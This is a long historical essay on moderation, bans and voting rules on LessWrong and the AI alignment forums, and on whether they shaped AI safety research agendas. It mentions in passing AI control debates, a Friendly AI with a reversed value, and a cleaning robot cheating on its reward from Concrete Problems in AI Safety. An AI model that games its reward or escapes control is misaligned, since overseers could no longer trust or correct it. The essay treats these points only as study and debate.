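To keep the discussion manageable, a member gave each objection its own thread. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, one reply said that trying to build Friendly AI at least gave humanity a chance, whereas not trying would almost certainly end in disaster. Other users answered that a botched attempt could be worse than none. They argued that a machine with no interest in people might simply kill them, but one built around human values with one sign reversed would try to bring about what people most want to avoid.

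Muehlhauser published a longer reply in July, arguing that the first objection depended on the second, since the danger of a Friendly agent counts against building one only if something safer is available. Karnofsky disagreed, because people might later think of safer approaches. He also objected when the Institute defended itself by describing its mission more broadly. If it existed to reduce AI risk by whatever means worked, he said, donors had fewer definite results to judge it by and needed more confidence in its staff.

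### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of funding work on AI risk. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell. He gave a fuller history in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

In 2012 he had been struck that almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed the Institute's arguments. He supposed that experts had good counterarguments but weren't bothering to make them, and his best guess was that these involved the difference between tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and came to think that most of their colleagues had no particular answer and had just not taken an interest.

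The biggest change came with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky thought its message was very similar to the Institute's and expected AI researchers to ignore or condemn it. Instead it attracted much favourable attention. Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents. Reports from an AI safety conference in early 2015 strengthened his new view. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which made it seem likely that agents would be easier to build than tools, and about deep learning, in which it is harder to see how a program reaches its answers.

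The official replies on LessWrong hardly appear in this account. He credited the Institute with improving its operations, but considered this one of the smaller factors. Some of his friends and colleagues had changed too, and he was sharing a house with a former researcher from Bostrom's institute. He considered this a minor influence, though he may have misjudged it.

Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* dates the launch of the foundation's AI grants to around 2015 and 2016, and says Karnofsky led it for many years before leaving in 2024. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky how AI could take over the world*, he oversaw billions of dollars in grants, with AI safety as one of several areas. He had earlier told donors to withhold their money, but he was now directing a great deal of money to the cause. The critic had adopted much of the view he had criticised,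 which is the reverse of how absorption usually happens.

He kept part of his old position. In 2016 he still thought that tools had some potential and that people in the community gave too little weight to learning from trial and error. When he left for a think tank, he wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was helping to design commitments for AI developers. Developers would watch for early signs of danger and promise to have protections ready in time or pause. This plan relies on testing at each stage, much as he had recommended in 2012.

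LessWrong users still discussed tool AI after Karnofsky's own enthusiasm for it had faded, in 2014 in a reading group on Bostrom's book, and in 2023 when the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued for tools and for banning AI that acts. A system administrator had commented in 2012 that whenever one of his programs answered a question reliably, he gave it the power to act with as little human input as possible. Companies later did much the same with language models, which most people first met as programs that answered questions and which now also work as agents. Karnofsky was right that a very capable system could run as a tool, but programmers had strong reasons to turn it into an agent.

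### Loosemore and the charge of suppression

In a May 2012 comment, Loosemore briefly repeated his objection to utility functions and his complaints about the ban, then called the community "cult-like" and said it "ruthlessly suppressed" dissent. He wrote that readers usually voted his comments down until they were almost invisible, and that he expected the same to happen to this one.

He had argued with Muehlhauser about this on Facebook a month earlier. The dispute began with an old LessWrong thread about philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but have no consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers uses them to argue that consciousness is something more than physics. Loosemore said on the thread that Yudkowsky had misunderstood this argument. He then complained on Facebook that all his contributions went into the "trash" less than 24 hours after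 Yudkowsky took a renewed interest. Chalmers himself had commented that Yudkowsky had got the argument wrong, and nobody had hidden his comments.

Muehlhauser replied that this was not censorship. Readers had voted Loosemore's comments down, the software had collapsed the worst-scoring ones, and anyone could still open them with a click. This regularly happened to established members too. Muehlhauser said he had strongly disagreed with Yudkowsky on the site and received many upvotes for it. But he also called Loosemore's complaint misleading to the point of dishonesty and compared it to the messages that had led to the 2006 ban.

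Loosemore asked in reply whether it would be censorship or a kind of vote if every member of Congress shouted whenever one particular member stood up to speak. Another user pointed out that a folded comment remains available, that nothing on LessWrong binds anyone, and that people can speak elsewhere. Muehlhauser was right that nobody had deleted anything, and "trash" was the wrong word. But folding did hide the comments from most readers, and that was still a form of exclusion even though many people did it together.

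### Why one critic rose and the other sank

When someone asked how a community that suppressed dissent could have upvoted Karnofsky, Loosemore answered that Karnofsky had great power and that the Institute's supporters deferred to him because "you want his money". GiveWell's recommendation would certainly have been valuable, but this explains the politeness of the official replies better than it explains the votes. Karnofsky was advising donors not to give, and upvoting his post would spread that advice by making it more prominent.

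A critic of Loosemore added that there was no reason to think even a tenth of the upvotes came from the Institute's staff, and that many LessWrong users did not support donating to it. That answers Loosemore, but it also weakens the votes as evidence of fair-mindedness. Some who upvoted Karnofsky may have agreed with him already, and the score does not distinguish them from supporters of the Institute who admired a good argument on the other side.

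Many readers said they valued the quality and tone of Karnofsky's post. One called his writing "eloquent, non-confrontational and rational". Karnofsky had read most of what the Institute published, answered likely replies in advance, used only public information, and explained exactly what would change his mind. Loosemore made serious accusations without links that would let readers check them. One reader reported upvoting his comment because the criticism seemed reasonable, then switching to a downvote after reading the discussion. Loosemore's manner got worse as the argument went on. He told one user that they had won the "Idiot of the Week award" and wrote that he now visited the site only to be entertained by its irrationality.

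A user who looked up Loosemore's earlier comments on LessWrong found that his second, from January, still stood at +8 and had probably once been higher. Two others from around that time had started out positive and later gone negative. The user suspected that at least one person had been voting down his comments regardless of what they said. If so, part of his low standing came from a personal campaign. The +8 also shows that readers were not hostile to him from the start.

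Karnofsky and Loosemore both complained that the Institute assumed a future AI would run on a utility function. Readers strongly upvoted Karnofsky's post, which made this complaint, so the complaint alone can't explain why Loosemore scored badly. The comparison shows little else, because Karnofsky had written a long post with its own page and Loosemore a comment halfway down someone else's, and the two also differed in reputation, manners, evidence and influence over donors.

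Chalmers and Loosemore are a closer comparison because both criticised Yudkowsky on the same point in the same thread. Chalmers had no grants to offer, so a critic could get a hearing without being a funder. But he was the leading authority on the argument in dispute, and readers may have deferred to him.

One user suggested that Loosemore open an account under another name and make his technical criticism without mentioning the ban or his credentials. The user meant this as advice on being useful, but doing so would also have been a better test than either comparison, because readers could not have voted on his reputation. There is no sign that he tried it.

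### Penalties for replies and mass downvoting

Later in 2012 LessWrong began deducting five karma points from users who replied to any comment at −3 or below. Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from "feeding" trolls, since a bad comment does more damage when it starts a long argument. An opponent of the rule said that readers plainly minded such replies less than Yudkowsky did, or they would have voted them down themselves. An ordinary downvote takes away one point, so this user complained that Yudkowsky had in effect multiplied his own vote by six by adding an automatic loss of five.

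The penalty also applied to people who wanted to help. One user had already lost points twice for answering comments that were not trolling. For twenty replies to a heavily downvoted critic like Loosemore, users would have lost 100 points in total, whether they were defending him, correcting him or asking him to explain. The penalty didn't always discourage replies, either. On one day soon after the change, a user found that all of the day's top comments were replies to heavily downvoted ones.

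LessWrong then stopped showing comments from downvoted threads in its list of recent comments. A user objected in the discussion of *Hide comments in downvoted threads is now active* that the two rules worked badly together. If a good conversation began in a hidden thread, someone would have to move it elsewhere and lose five points for leaving a note saying where it had gone. Others liked the change because a bad comment needs refuting less when few people see it.

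These rules did not address users who misused their votes. In 2014 a site developer reported one such case to the moderator Kaj Sotala, in a message reproduced in *Meta policy for dealing with users*. One user had cast hundreds of downvotes on another's comments, covering more than half of them, while the votes of the victim's next most persistent downvoter totalled −15. The developer suggested asking the voter to explain, cancelling each downvote with an upvote from an official account, or adjusting either person's karma. He said the moderators should choose because the problem was not technical. Restoring only the victim's karma total would not have moved the downvoted comments back up the page.

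The cap on downvotes offered little protection against this. One participant in the 2012 argument had 9,072 points, enough for more than 36,000 downvotes. Even ten points allowed 40, and a user in *Downvote stalkers driving members away* thought that was enough to do a newcomer serious harm. This user proposed requiring 100 points before anyone could downvote. Others discussed abolishing downvotes, but one member warned that a system with only upvotes would encourage cliques and pandering.

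## Invitation-only posting and author moderation after 2014

Downvoting could hide bad comments on LessWrong but not make the site look like a place for mathematical research. Around the end of 2014, a small group connected with MIRI began posting on a separate site, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which opened to other contributors in March 2015. According to *New forum for MIRI research* (2015), academics whom MIRI had sent to LessWrong wondered why people there were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter alongside decision theory.

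### The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

Patrick LaVictoire (2015) explained in *Welcome, new contributors!* that many of the new forum's early users came from a closed email group on decision theory. MIRI wanted a site more focused than LessWrong, but one that outsiders could read and eventually join. When the forum opened, the plan was to admit outsiders' work in stages.

1. The administrators invited members, who could post, comment and "Like" one another's contributions.
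2. Anyone else could sign in with a Facebook account and submit a link to something they had published elsewhere. Only members could see it at first.
3. After one Like, members could reply to it. After two, the public could see it.
4. An outsider who submitted good original work could expect an invitation.

This filter screened contributions before publication, so moderators had less need to remove anyone. But links with fewer than two Likes stayed hidden, so later readers can't tell which objections the members passed over.

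The forum's moderators might also close discussions of general advances in AI and machine learning, existential risk or "non-technical philosophizing" unless they applied directly to MIRI's research. One LessWrong user was astonished that a forum about safe AI would treat AI as off-topic, called the forum an "anti-rationalist ivory tower" and refused to take part. The user argued that theory and practice usually advance together, and proposed starting with a modest problem, such as recommendation software that shows whisky advertisements to alcoholics.

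A graduate student who worked for MIRI answered that researchers should first find a safe design for a machine with unlimited computing power and then scale it down. The student said a post on whether deep learning could acquire human values would be welcome, as would small-scale experiments in teaching a machine values. The rule was therefore less strict than the critic feared, but practical researchers still had to show that their work was relevant.

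The two sides also disagreed about when AGI would arrive. The critic expected the first AGI in 10 to 15 years and thought a theory that was useless until nearly complete would come too late. Another user, whose median estimate was about 2070, called that timeline delusional. By late 2026, the critic's estimate looked much better than the other user's.

### The AI Alignment Forum

The narrow topic rule lasted about three years. In July 2018 Raymond Arnold, the LessWrong moderator who posts as Raemon, announced a replacement in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*. Arnold (2018) wrote that MIRI's approach was only one of several and that researchers with different approaches needed to talk to each other. He also thought they needed a "semi-private forum".

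The AI Alignment Forum opened fully that October. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) wrote that one of its main goals was to make it easier for new people to start technical research. That goal seems odd for a site with 50 to 100 members, most of them from organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind, though everything on the forum also appeared on LessWrong, with which it shared a database.

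| Person | On the Alignment Forum | On LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Posts, comments, votes, and promotes other people's work from LessWrong | Can do the same as any user |
| Author of promoted work | Votes, and answers comments on that work | Can do the same as any user |
| Anyone else | Reads, and since August 2021 can submit work for review | Can post and comment, including on the forum's posts |

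The Alignment Forum was much more open than Yudkowsky's 1999 Singularitarian list, which outsiders could not normally read. A critic could reply on LessWrong to any Alignment Forum post the same day, but researchers who read only the forum would not see the reply unless a member or an administrator promoted it.

Some LessWrong users disliked this arrangement. One complained of "explicit status stratification", because the site now marked approved people's posts and votes with a special symbol.

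The members' tastes probably also affected which outside work they promoted. *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) includes a survey of 34 early users, who rated how often they wanted to see various kinds of post on a scale where 4 meant every week or two and 2 meant every three or four months. Theoretical work of the kind MIRI did averaged 4.4, machine-learning work 4.2, informal discussion of "very core background questions" 3.3, and typical forecasting of AGI 2.2. Objections to the dominant framing often concern background questions or forecasts, so outsiders who doubted a premise were less likely to interest the members than those with a new theorem.

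### An applicant without an answer

In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a doctoral student in neural network interpretability described three unanswered applications and said that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier. The student's co-author, who was a member, posted their review of 70 papers on the forum, but the student could not reply to comments on it. The student learned how people became members only because the co-author knew a moderator, and warned that the forum could look like an "old boys' club".

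A moderator apologised and said a software bug had caused the problem with replies. The application form was meant to collect information for later rounds of invitations, and the team did not normally reply to applicants. But the moderator defended the closed membership. Nearly all the researchers the team consulted while planning the forum had said they would not take part in an open one. Members could also promote anyone's work, which made them more like curators than authors, and the team invited only people whose judgment it trusted.

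The student replied that academic conferences are selective too, but that anyone can submit a paper and get a decision. The moderator had rejected a submission queue because it would take too much staff time and leave authors waiting days for a response. By August, however, the forum had a queue that let outsiders submit work directly and get a decision within three days, with at least a sentence of explanation for rejections. Their work appeared on LessWrong in the meantime, which addressed the moderator's concern about delays.

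The forum seems to have absorbed this criticism. After the complaint, the moderator wrote that it had helped the team think about improvements, and the rules changed within months. The student accepted the field's main concerns, so the silence was probably due to neglect rather than doctrine. An applicant who rejected those concerns could have met the same silence and would have had no way to tell which of the two was the cause.

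### Authors as moderators

Meanwhile, LessWrong was letting authors moderate comments on their own posts. *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* (2018) gave this power to users with 100 karma on their personal blog posts, and to users with 2,000 karma also on their posts that the site had promoted to its front page. Each author chose a moderation style, from "Easy Going" to "Reign of Terror", which meant deleting anything the author judged annoying or counterproductive. Authors could delete comments, remove whole threads without a trace, and block a user from one or all of their own posts. By 2026 the 100-karma threshold had dropped to 50, and the other was still 2,000.

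Oliver Habryka, who had led the site since its relaunch in 2017, hoped that authors would develop competing cultures and that the best authors would feel safe posting. One commenter suspected that the site gave authors moderation powers because Yudkowsky had made them a condition of taking part, and said the 2,000-point threshold gave them to him while excluding most other writers. Habryka confirmed that Yudkowsky would cross-post his work only if he could delete comments, and that traceless deletion was added partly at Yudkowsky's request. But Habryka said he had wanted authors to moderate their own pages before he discussed the new site with Yudkowsky.

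Said Achmiz, who helped build GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, thought deleting comments without a trace was dangerous and asked for a public log of every deletion and block. Habryka had not considered this and liked the idea. Largely because of Achmiz, whom LessWrong would later ban, the site added a log that let readers check how authors used their powers. Years afterwards, a user found that the log displayed only ten deleted comments because a button had gone missing.

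### Limits on low-karma users

As AI became more prominent in 2023, many more newcomers arrived to discuss it. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, Arnold suggested limiting every new user to one comment a day and one post a week until they had received some upvotes. The automatic limits he described in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (2023) were milder for most newcomers. The table gives some of the rules as of January 2025. "Recent" refers to a user's last 20 posts and comments.

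| User's record | Comments allowed |
|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | 3 a day |
| Total karma of −1 or lower | 1 a day |
| Recent karma of −15 or lower from at least 4 downvoters, with total karma of 500 or less | 1 every three days |
| Karma of −30 or lower in the past month from at least 5 downvoters, with negative total karma | 1 a week |

Arnold considered the objection that these limits would punish disagreement. He thought complaints usually came from people who argued badly or repeated old points, and that readers rewarded well-written dissent. But he acknowledged that low-quality posts tended to gain points if they agreed with the consensus and lose points if they didn't.

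Suppose two newcomers each write five mediocre comments. One agrees with most readers, gains a point each time, and ends with 5 karma, which is enough to escape the default limit. The other disagrees, loses a point each time, and ends with −5, which allows only one comment a day. Newcomers who disagree with most readers therefore have to write well from the start, without the time to improve that others get.

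The requirement for several downvoters was supposed to stop one angry reader from silencing someone. Arnold later recognised that it didn't work well. People who comment a lot usually have a few downvoters already, so one more strong downvote, which can be worth six points or more, may push them over the limit. A user in *Rate limiting as a mod tool* had worried that anyone could search for people with poor recent scores and vote them off the site.

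AI-written text made it harder for some newcomers to participate. In a policy introduced in March 2025, LessWrong told users to check and edit text produced by language models and not to post anything they had not verified. One user reported using AI to help write a criticism of a very long post, being downvoted after saying so, and then having to wait seven days to comment again. The user thought a single opponent was responsible. A moderator doubted that but agreed that such a harsh limit after one exchange seemed "quite bad".

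Moderators could also impose limits by hand. In April 2024 Gerald Monroe, a user who was less worried about AI than most of the site's users, suspected that moderators were restricting people who shared his views. He went through the restricted users one by one in *What's with all the bans recently* (2024) and found several who thought AI would probably be disastrous. He concluded that views on AI did not explain the pattern.

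Habryka replied that he set a higher standard for restricting people who disagreed with him, but that he did judge how they reasoned. Monroe's count carries some weight because it contradicted his own suspicion, but it can't rule out bias among voters. The software flagged people who received several downvotes from users with more than 1,000 karma, and moderators restricted about 60% of those flagged. The restricted users saw no explanation when they tried to comment.

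### Wei Dai and the dispute of 2025

In the summer of 2025 an author blocked Achmiz from commenting on his posts. Achmiz complained on his own page, where he and others called the author a coward. Wei Dai, the owner of everything-list, then argued in the comments on the 2018 announcement that authors should not have this power.

Dai thought the rule relied too much on people's rationality, because authors would have to judge critics when they were most likely to be biased and would be tempted to silence the most effective ones. He did not trust himself with the power and had more or less committed to never using it. A moderator answered that a blocked critic could still write a separate post, which more people might read. Dai called blocking "a localized silencing" and asked what an author could gain from it if it neither discouraged criticism nor hid it.

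Blocking an unpleasant critic might give an author some peace. But Dai was right that it harms other readers, who see a discussion without its strongest objections and may not know that anyone is missing. A second moderator, who shared some of this worry, suggested moving blocked users' comments to a folded section, making high-karma users harder to block, or displaying critics' own posts prominently above the comments. Another participant preferred a button that let authors ignore a person without hiding that person's comments from everyone else.

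### The ban of Said Achmiz

Soon afterwards Habryka banned Achmiz from the whole site for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka (2025) wrote that he had spent about a hundred hours almost every year trying to change how Achmiz commented. The moderators had first warned Achmiz around 2017. In 2023, after his long conflict with another user, Duncan Sabien, they limited him to three comments per post per week for three months.

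Habryka objected to a pattern in Achmiz's comments more than to any single comment. Achmiz would ask a short question that implied the author had been careless, then dismiss the answer as inadequate. If anyone objected, he would say he was only discussing the subject. Habryka guessed that a good reply takes about five times as long to write as a critical comment. He thought authors could not realistically ignore Achmiz, because other readers would take silence as a sign that the author had no answer.

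Authors could already block Achmiz, but Habryka said Achmiz attacked those who did, which made others reluctant to do the same. After the 2023 limit, Achmiz behaved better for a few months and then went back to his earlier behavior. Habryka also said that Achmiz's work on GreaterWrong and other sites had greatly delayed the ban.

In May 2026, Zack Davis defended Achmiz at length in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*. He called Achmiz a friend and the wisest person he knew, and valued him as a critic who would not pretend to understand things he didn't. Davis argued that LessWrong could not force people to improve their arguments without commenters who pointed out every flaw. He wrote that honest authors benefit from good questions and that readers can downvote bad ones.

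Davis also checked the claim that Achmiz had discouraged leading authors. In June 2025 Habryka had named five such authors, including himself, and mentioned dozens of others. Scott Alexander, one of the five, told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and remembered no personal experience with him. Jacob Falkovich, also among the five, had written in 2018 that his impression of Achmiz had "flipped entirely to become positive". Habryka replied that he was relying on old conversations with both men.

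Other complaints were real. Sabien had withheld a post because of Achmiz, and Elizabeth van Nostrand, who was also on Habryka's list, thought it would be good if Achmiz left. But two of the authors who disliked his comments had opposed a sitewide ban or thought letting authors block him was enough. Only eight users had blocked him. Davis therefore has a good case that the moderators overstated the complaints and could have used a milder remedy. He is less convincing about how much Achmiz discouraged authors, since the people a critic discourages most may leave without complaining.

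Habryka said he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors. He had considered appointing independent judges but decided against it, because they would have less at stake and might care more about reaching a decision that was easy to defend. He described the site's tradition as "unilateral dictatorship" by its head administrator. Anyone who disagreed could leave, or try to persuade Yudkowsky or the board of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the site, to replace him. Davis pointed out that the site's 2017 relaunch had rested on the opposite idea, that the community needed one shared place for its conversation.

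Habryka gave Achmiz ten days to send a statement for the announcement and two weeks to answer comments in one thread, which was more opportunity to respond than Loosemore got in 2006.

Achmiz was banned for his conduct. None of Habryka's stated reasons concerned AI, and his main example came from a 2018 discussion about whether an explanation of yeast was good enough to teach someone to bake or make cider. Davis, who had reason to look for a hidden motive, did not argue that Achmiz's views on AI were the cause. But Achmiz also believed that authors who blocked critics were acting in bad faith, and saying so contributed to his removal. That opinion about how to run the forum is hard to separate from the conduct Habryka objected to.

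### Pope and Belrose's case for optimism

The treatment of Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, both machine-learning researchers, is a better test of how LessWrong handled disagreement about AI. In March 2023 Pope posted a long reply on LessWrong to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky often compared training an AI to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. Pope answered that evolution shaped the brain's learning process and left each brain to learn its values during its lifetime. He argued that training a network resembles this lifetime learning, and that engineers have far more control over training than evolution had over what people learned.

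The post scored several hundred points. Yudkowsky commented that it was long and asked Pope to name its strongest part so he could see whether it held up. A later version of the evolution argument won one of the two first prizes, worth $50,000, in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI.

Pope and Belrose published their essay, *AI is easy to control*, that November on their website, AI Optimism. They argued that engineers can read and change every number in a neural network, run it repeatedly in any situation, and adjust the whole network towards the behaviour they want. They added that parents and governments have much cruder ways of influencing people, yet most people turn out reasonably decent. They put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 1%.

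Within days the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied at length on LessWrong, praising the essay as substantive but objecting that engineers can read all the numbers without knowing what they mean. He also thought most of the argument would fail if future systems learned very differently from language models. Even if control turned out to be technically easy, as the title claimed, he would still worry that competing developers would not use it. He therefore did not accept the conclusion that the risk was small, while Pope and Belrose conceded only that it was not zero.

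Nobody kept this case off LessWrong, and Belrose and Pope posted another joint critique there in February 2024. Belrose's comments were less popular than Pope's long post. Two months later Monroe, who considered Belrose one of the site's best contributors on how AI systems really work, pointed to a "wall of downvotes" on Belrose's comments. LessWrong lets readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, which is meant to keep disagreement out of its karma score. One rate-limited user said readers often lowered the karma of comments they disagreed with anyway.

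## Whether moderation changed what researchers worked on

Bans and downvotes change what people read on one website, but they are much less likely to change which problems a field's funded researchers work on, because researchers also read papers, change jobs and follow grant money.

### The conditions for an effect

For a ban or a topic rule to alter a research agenda, three things would have to be true.

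1. **The forum supplied researchers or funders.** If its readers neither did research nor paid for it, hiding an argument from them could not change what researchers did.
2. **The critic had no other outlet.** A critic who can make the same argument at a conference or on a rival list can still reach researchers.
3. **The idea did not come back by another route.** If somebody else proposes it a few years later and researchers take it up, the exclusion caused a delay at most.

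Any effect of moderation shrinks quickly when these conditions are only partly met. Suppose a field gains 100 researchers, 60 of them through a forum, and 10% of those 60 would have worked on an objection after reading it there. A ban then means six fewer researchers work on the objection, or three fewer if half of the six come across it somewhere else. But losing three people matters a great deal in a field of ten, because early researchers often later decide whom to hire and what to fund.

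The table applies the conditions to four of the exclusions.

| Exclusion | Did the forum supply researchers or funders? | Other outlets | Return of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosemore's ban from SL4, 2006 | Probably a few | Other lists, an academic book and a symposium | On LessWrong by 2012 |
| Ban on Roko's subject, 2010 to 2015 | Yes | Other websites, though few with experts on the decision theory involved | Public research on threats, mostly after 2015 |
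| Topic rule of the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, 2015 to 2018 | Yes, for MIRI's kind of theory | LessWrong, universities and AI companies | On the Alignment Forum from 2018 |
| LessWrong's limits on low-karma users, from 2023 | Yes | Personal websites and conferences | Hard to trace |

The ban on Roko's subject comes closest to meeting all three conditions, and even there the likely effect was a delay.

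LessWrong clearly met the condition about supply. The Singularity Institute recruited there, as did effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, though less directly. In a survey of effective altruists, 26% of those who favoured work on AI and the long-term future had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, compared with 12% of all respondents. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the whole modern field of AI alignment to Yudkowsky's work. But LessWrong also spread Yudkowsky's essays to the researchers it supplied, so the same figures would appear even if the moderators had never removed anything.

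### Dai's three founder effects

Some of the best evidence about Yudkowsky's lasting influence comes from Wei Dai, who argued with him for many years without losing the right to post. In *Wei Dai's Shortform* in 2025, Dai listed three of Yudkowsky's "founder effects" that he thought still harmed the field. Biologists use the term for traits that are common in a population mainly because its few founders happened to have them.

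The first was the plan to race to build a Friendly AI before somebody else built an unfriendly one. Dai wrote that he had argued against it repeatedly "from the beginning". He recalled that the three people at MIRI who thought most about strategy around 2012 sometimes answered him. He said that only Yudkowsky later changed his mind, and that Yudkowsky was now trying hard to undo the plan's influence. Muehlhauser, another of the three, went on to lead Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, so he could take views he had formed at a small institute to a much larger funder.

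One researcher replied that the race was still necessary and that people could try to ban unfriendly AI at the same time. Another commenter answered that even if a friendly AI has to come first, building one doesn't have to be the main plan. This commenter thought OpenAI had made the same mistake when it drifted from ensuring that AI benefits everyone to building that AI itself.

Yudkowsky's 1999 charter for the Singularitarian list kept its members from debating whether anyone should hurry towards superintelligence. SL4 and LessWrong had no such rule, but the plan to hurry survived even though Dai could attack it there for years.

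Dai's second founder effect was a ranking of philosophical problems. People in the field came to treat metaethics, the study of what makes moral claims true, as solved. They thought they could put off questions about values but had to solve decision theory, so it became the most important open philosophical problem for AI safety. Dai had argued "somewhat" against this, but admitted that he might not have tried hard enough because he already had ideas about decision theory and the ranking made them seem central.

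Some evidence suggests that this ranking depended on Yudkowsky personally. By Dai's account, Yudkowsky delayed publishing his timeless decision theory so that he could test people at the Institute, giving them hints and asking them to work out what he had found. None of them got close until Dai posted his own updateless theory. Dai also observed that OpenAI and Anthropic, where Yudkowsky has less influence, say little about decision theory in their official publications, and that academic philosophers who study the subject show little interest in the updateless version. Others told him that safety staff at the companies discuss it privately. One thought similar ideas would have become popular anyway once people began thinking about digital minds.

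Moderation is more likely to have contributed to this founder effect than to the other two. Yudkowsky removed some of Caledonian's comments during the 2008 argument over his own metaethics. If those comments included a good objection, readers who missed it had less reason to doubt that the subject was settled, though they could still read Richard's challenge to the same theory.

The third founder effect was confidence. According to Dai, people in the field believed that academic philosophers were not very good at their jobs, that philosophical problems were not that hard, and that alignment researchers could solve them while building a safe AI. Dai agreed that academic philosophy has serious faults but thought the problems were also hard. He knew of only one professional philosopher, Amanda Askell, working at any company trying to build aligned AGI. He compared this to building a fusion reactor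 with engineers and no physicists.

The researcher who had defended the race also defended some of this confidence, arguing that theoretical computer science has finally made the old problems tractable. Another reader objected that restating the problems in the terms of that field removes what made people care about them.

All three beliefs could have spread without anyone being removed from a forum. Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays, co-founded an institute that paid people to work on the problems he thought important, and recruited many of them from his readers. If moderation influenced what people worked on, interest in an excluded idea should fall when a rule begins and recover when the rule ends, or the idea should do better on lists without the rule. The founder effects instead persisted among people who could read and reply to Dai's objections, which suggests that they came from persuasion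 and hiring.

However, the two kinds of influence are hard to separate completely, because an essay is more persuasive if its author can delete the best reply to it, as Yudkowsky could on Overcoming Bias.

### Studies of the field

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and four colleagues looked at how people enter AI safety and come to share its beliefs. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argued that several overlapping movements had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined four activities that sustain it:

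- building a community through web forums and career advice
- forecasting the progress of AI
- research on AI safety
- prize competitions

Moderation affects what appears on the forums, but it isn't one of the four. In the Overthink interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed described a set of books that newcomers read, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and grants from sympathetic donors. Someone who read those books and applied for those grants could adopt the dominant framing without ever coming across a ban.

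Ahmed's team began in 2022 with the recipients of grants from the Future Fund, the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. This was a sensible way to find people who were getting funding, but it was unlikely to find those who had lost interest or failed to get in. The team also did not estimate how much each activity changed anyone's research.

In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 preprints, which are papers that researchers put online without waiting for a journal. They used software to group the research by content, without defining the groups in advance, and settled on five: agents, theoretical foundations, tools, governance and human values. Theoretical work appeared mainly on the forum, and applied work mainly in preprints.

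LessWrong's moderators had no say over the preprints, so any effect of the forum's membership rules on research would most likely appear in the theoretical work. But the division could also have a simpler cause, since MIRI had started the forum's predecessor specifically for its own kind of theory. A map of published work also leaves out projects that people abandoned after a hostile reception.

*From Paperclips to Bombs* examines how discussion of AI risk on LessWrong changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It covers 884 posts about AI risk and alignment from the year before and the year after the release. The researchers separated "abstract" risks, such as a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips, from "tangible" ones, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. They wrote 32 example sentences for each kind and used software to measure which set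 each post resembled more. On 40 posts that people had also classified, the software matched their joint classification 85% of the time, while the people agreed with one another about 80% of the time.

The share of posts about tangible risks rose from 28.5% to 39.5% after ChatGPT appeared, and rose again by a smaller amount after GPT-4 was released in March 2023. Most authors wrote about both kinds of risk, so the change did not come from one faction replacing another. LessWrong tightened its moderation of newcomers in April 2023, which may have affected later posts, but the shift had begun months earlier. ChatGPT's release changed the forum's agenda within months, after Dai had spent years arguing for changes to parts of it.

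LessWrong's moderators review every newcomer's first contribution, and the researchers counted only posts that were approved. Their figures therefore can't show whether the rejected posts were more sceptical than the approved ones.

Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 people working in AI safety what mistakes the field had made. Nine thought the field relied too much on abstract arguments, particularly those in Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Eight called it too insular. Four thought too many people adopted the views of a few leaders, and one of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many do so without realising it.

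Most of these complaints are about what the founders wrote and how readily others believed it. Holly Elmore came closest to alleging exclusion. She suspected that rationalists, the community around LessWrong, were deliberately insular and wanted to keep out people they considered stupid. Yudkowsky had recommended something similar in his essay on well-kept gardens.

The interviewer looked for a range of opinions, and nobody from MIRI was available. The counts are also minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview. Still, the interviews show that people could reject much of the founders' approach and keep working in the field. One of the 17 interviewees was Nora Belrose, whose criticism had scored poorly in LessWrong's voting.

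### Explanations other than moderation

The success of deep learning explains the largest change in the research agenda, from theory to experiments, better than any forum rule does. Evan Hubinger, who defended MIRI in the same interviews, pointed out that when its researchers did most of their theoretical work, nobody had a capable general-purpose model to experiment on, so theory was the best they could do. Once such models existed, he thought "the best work to do is all empirical".

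Hubinger's explanation is incomplete. People could experiment with small learning systems well before 2015, and the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum's topic rule may have kept some of that work off the forum. But the rule could not have kept that work out of the field for long, because machine-learning researchers were about to arrive with their own methods and places to publish.

Around 2016 researchers began to list different problems. That year Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which covered problems such as how to stop a cleaning robot from breaking things or cheating on its reward. Engineers could study these problems on existing systems without first settling what an ideal superintelligence would do.

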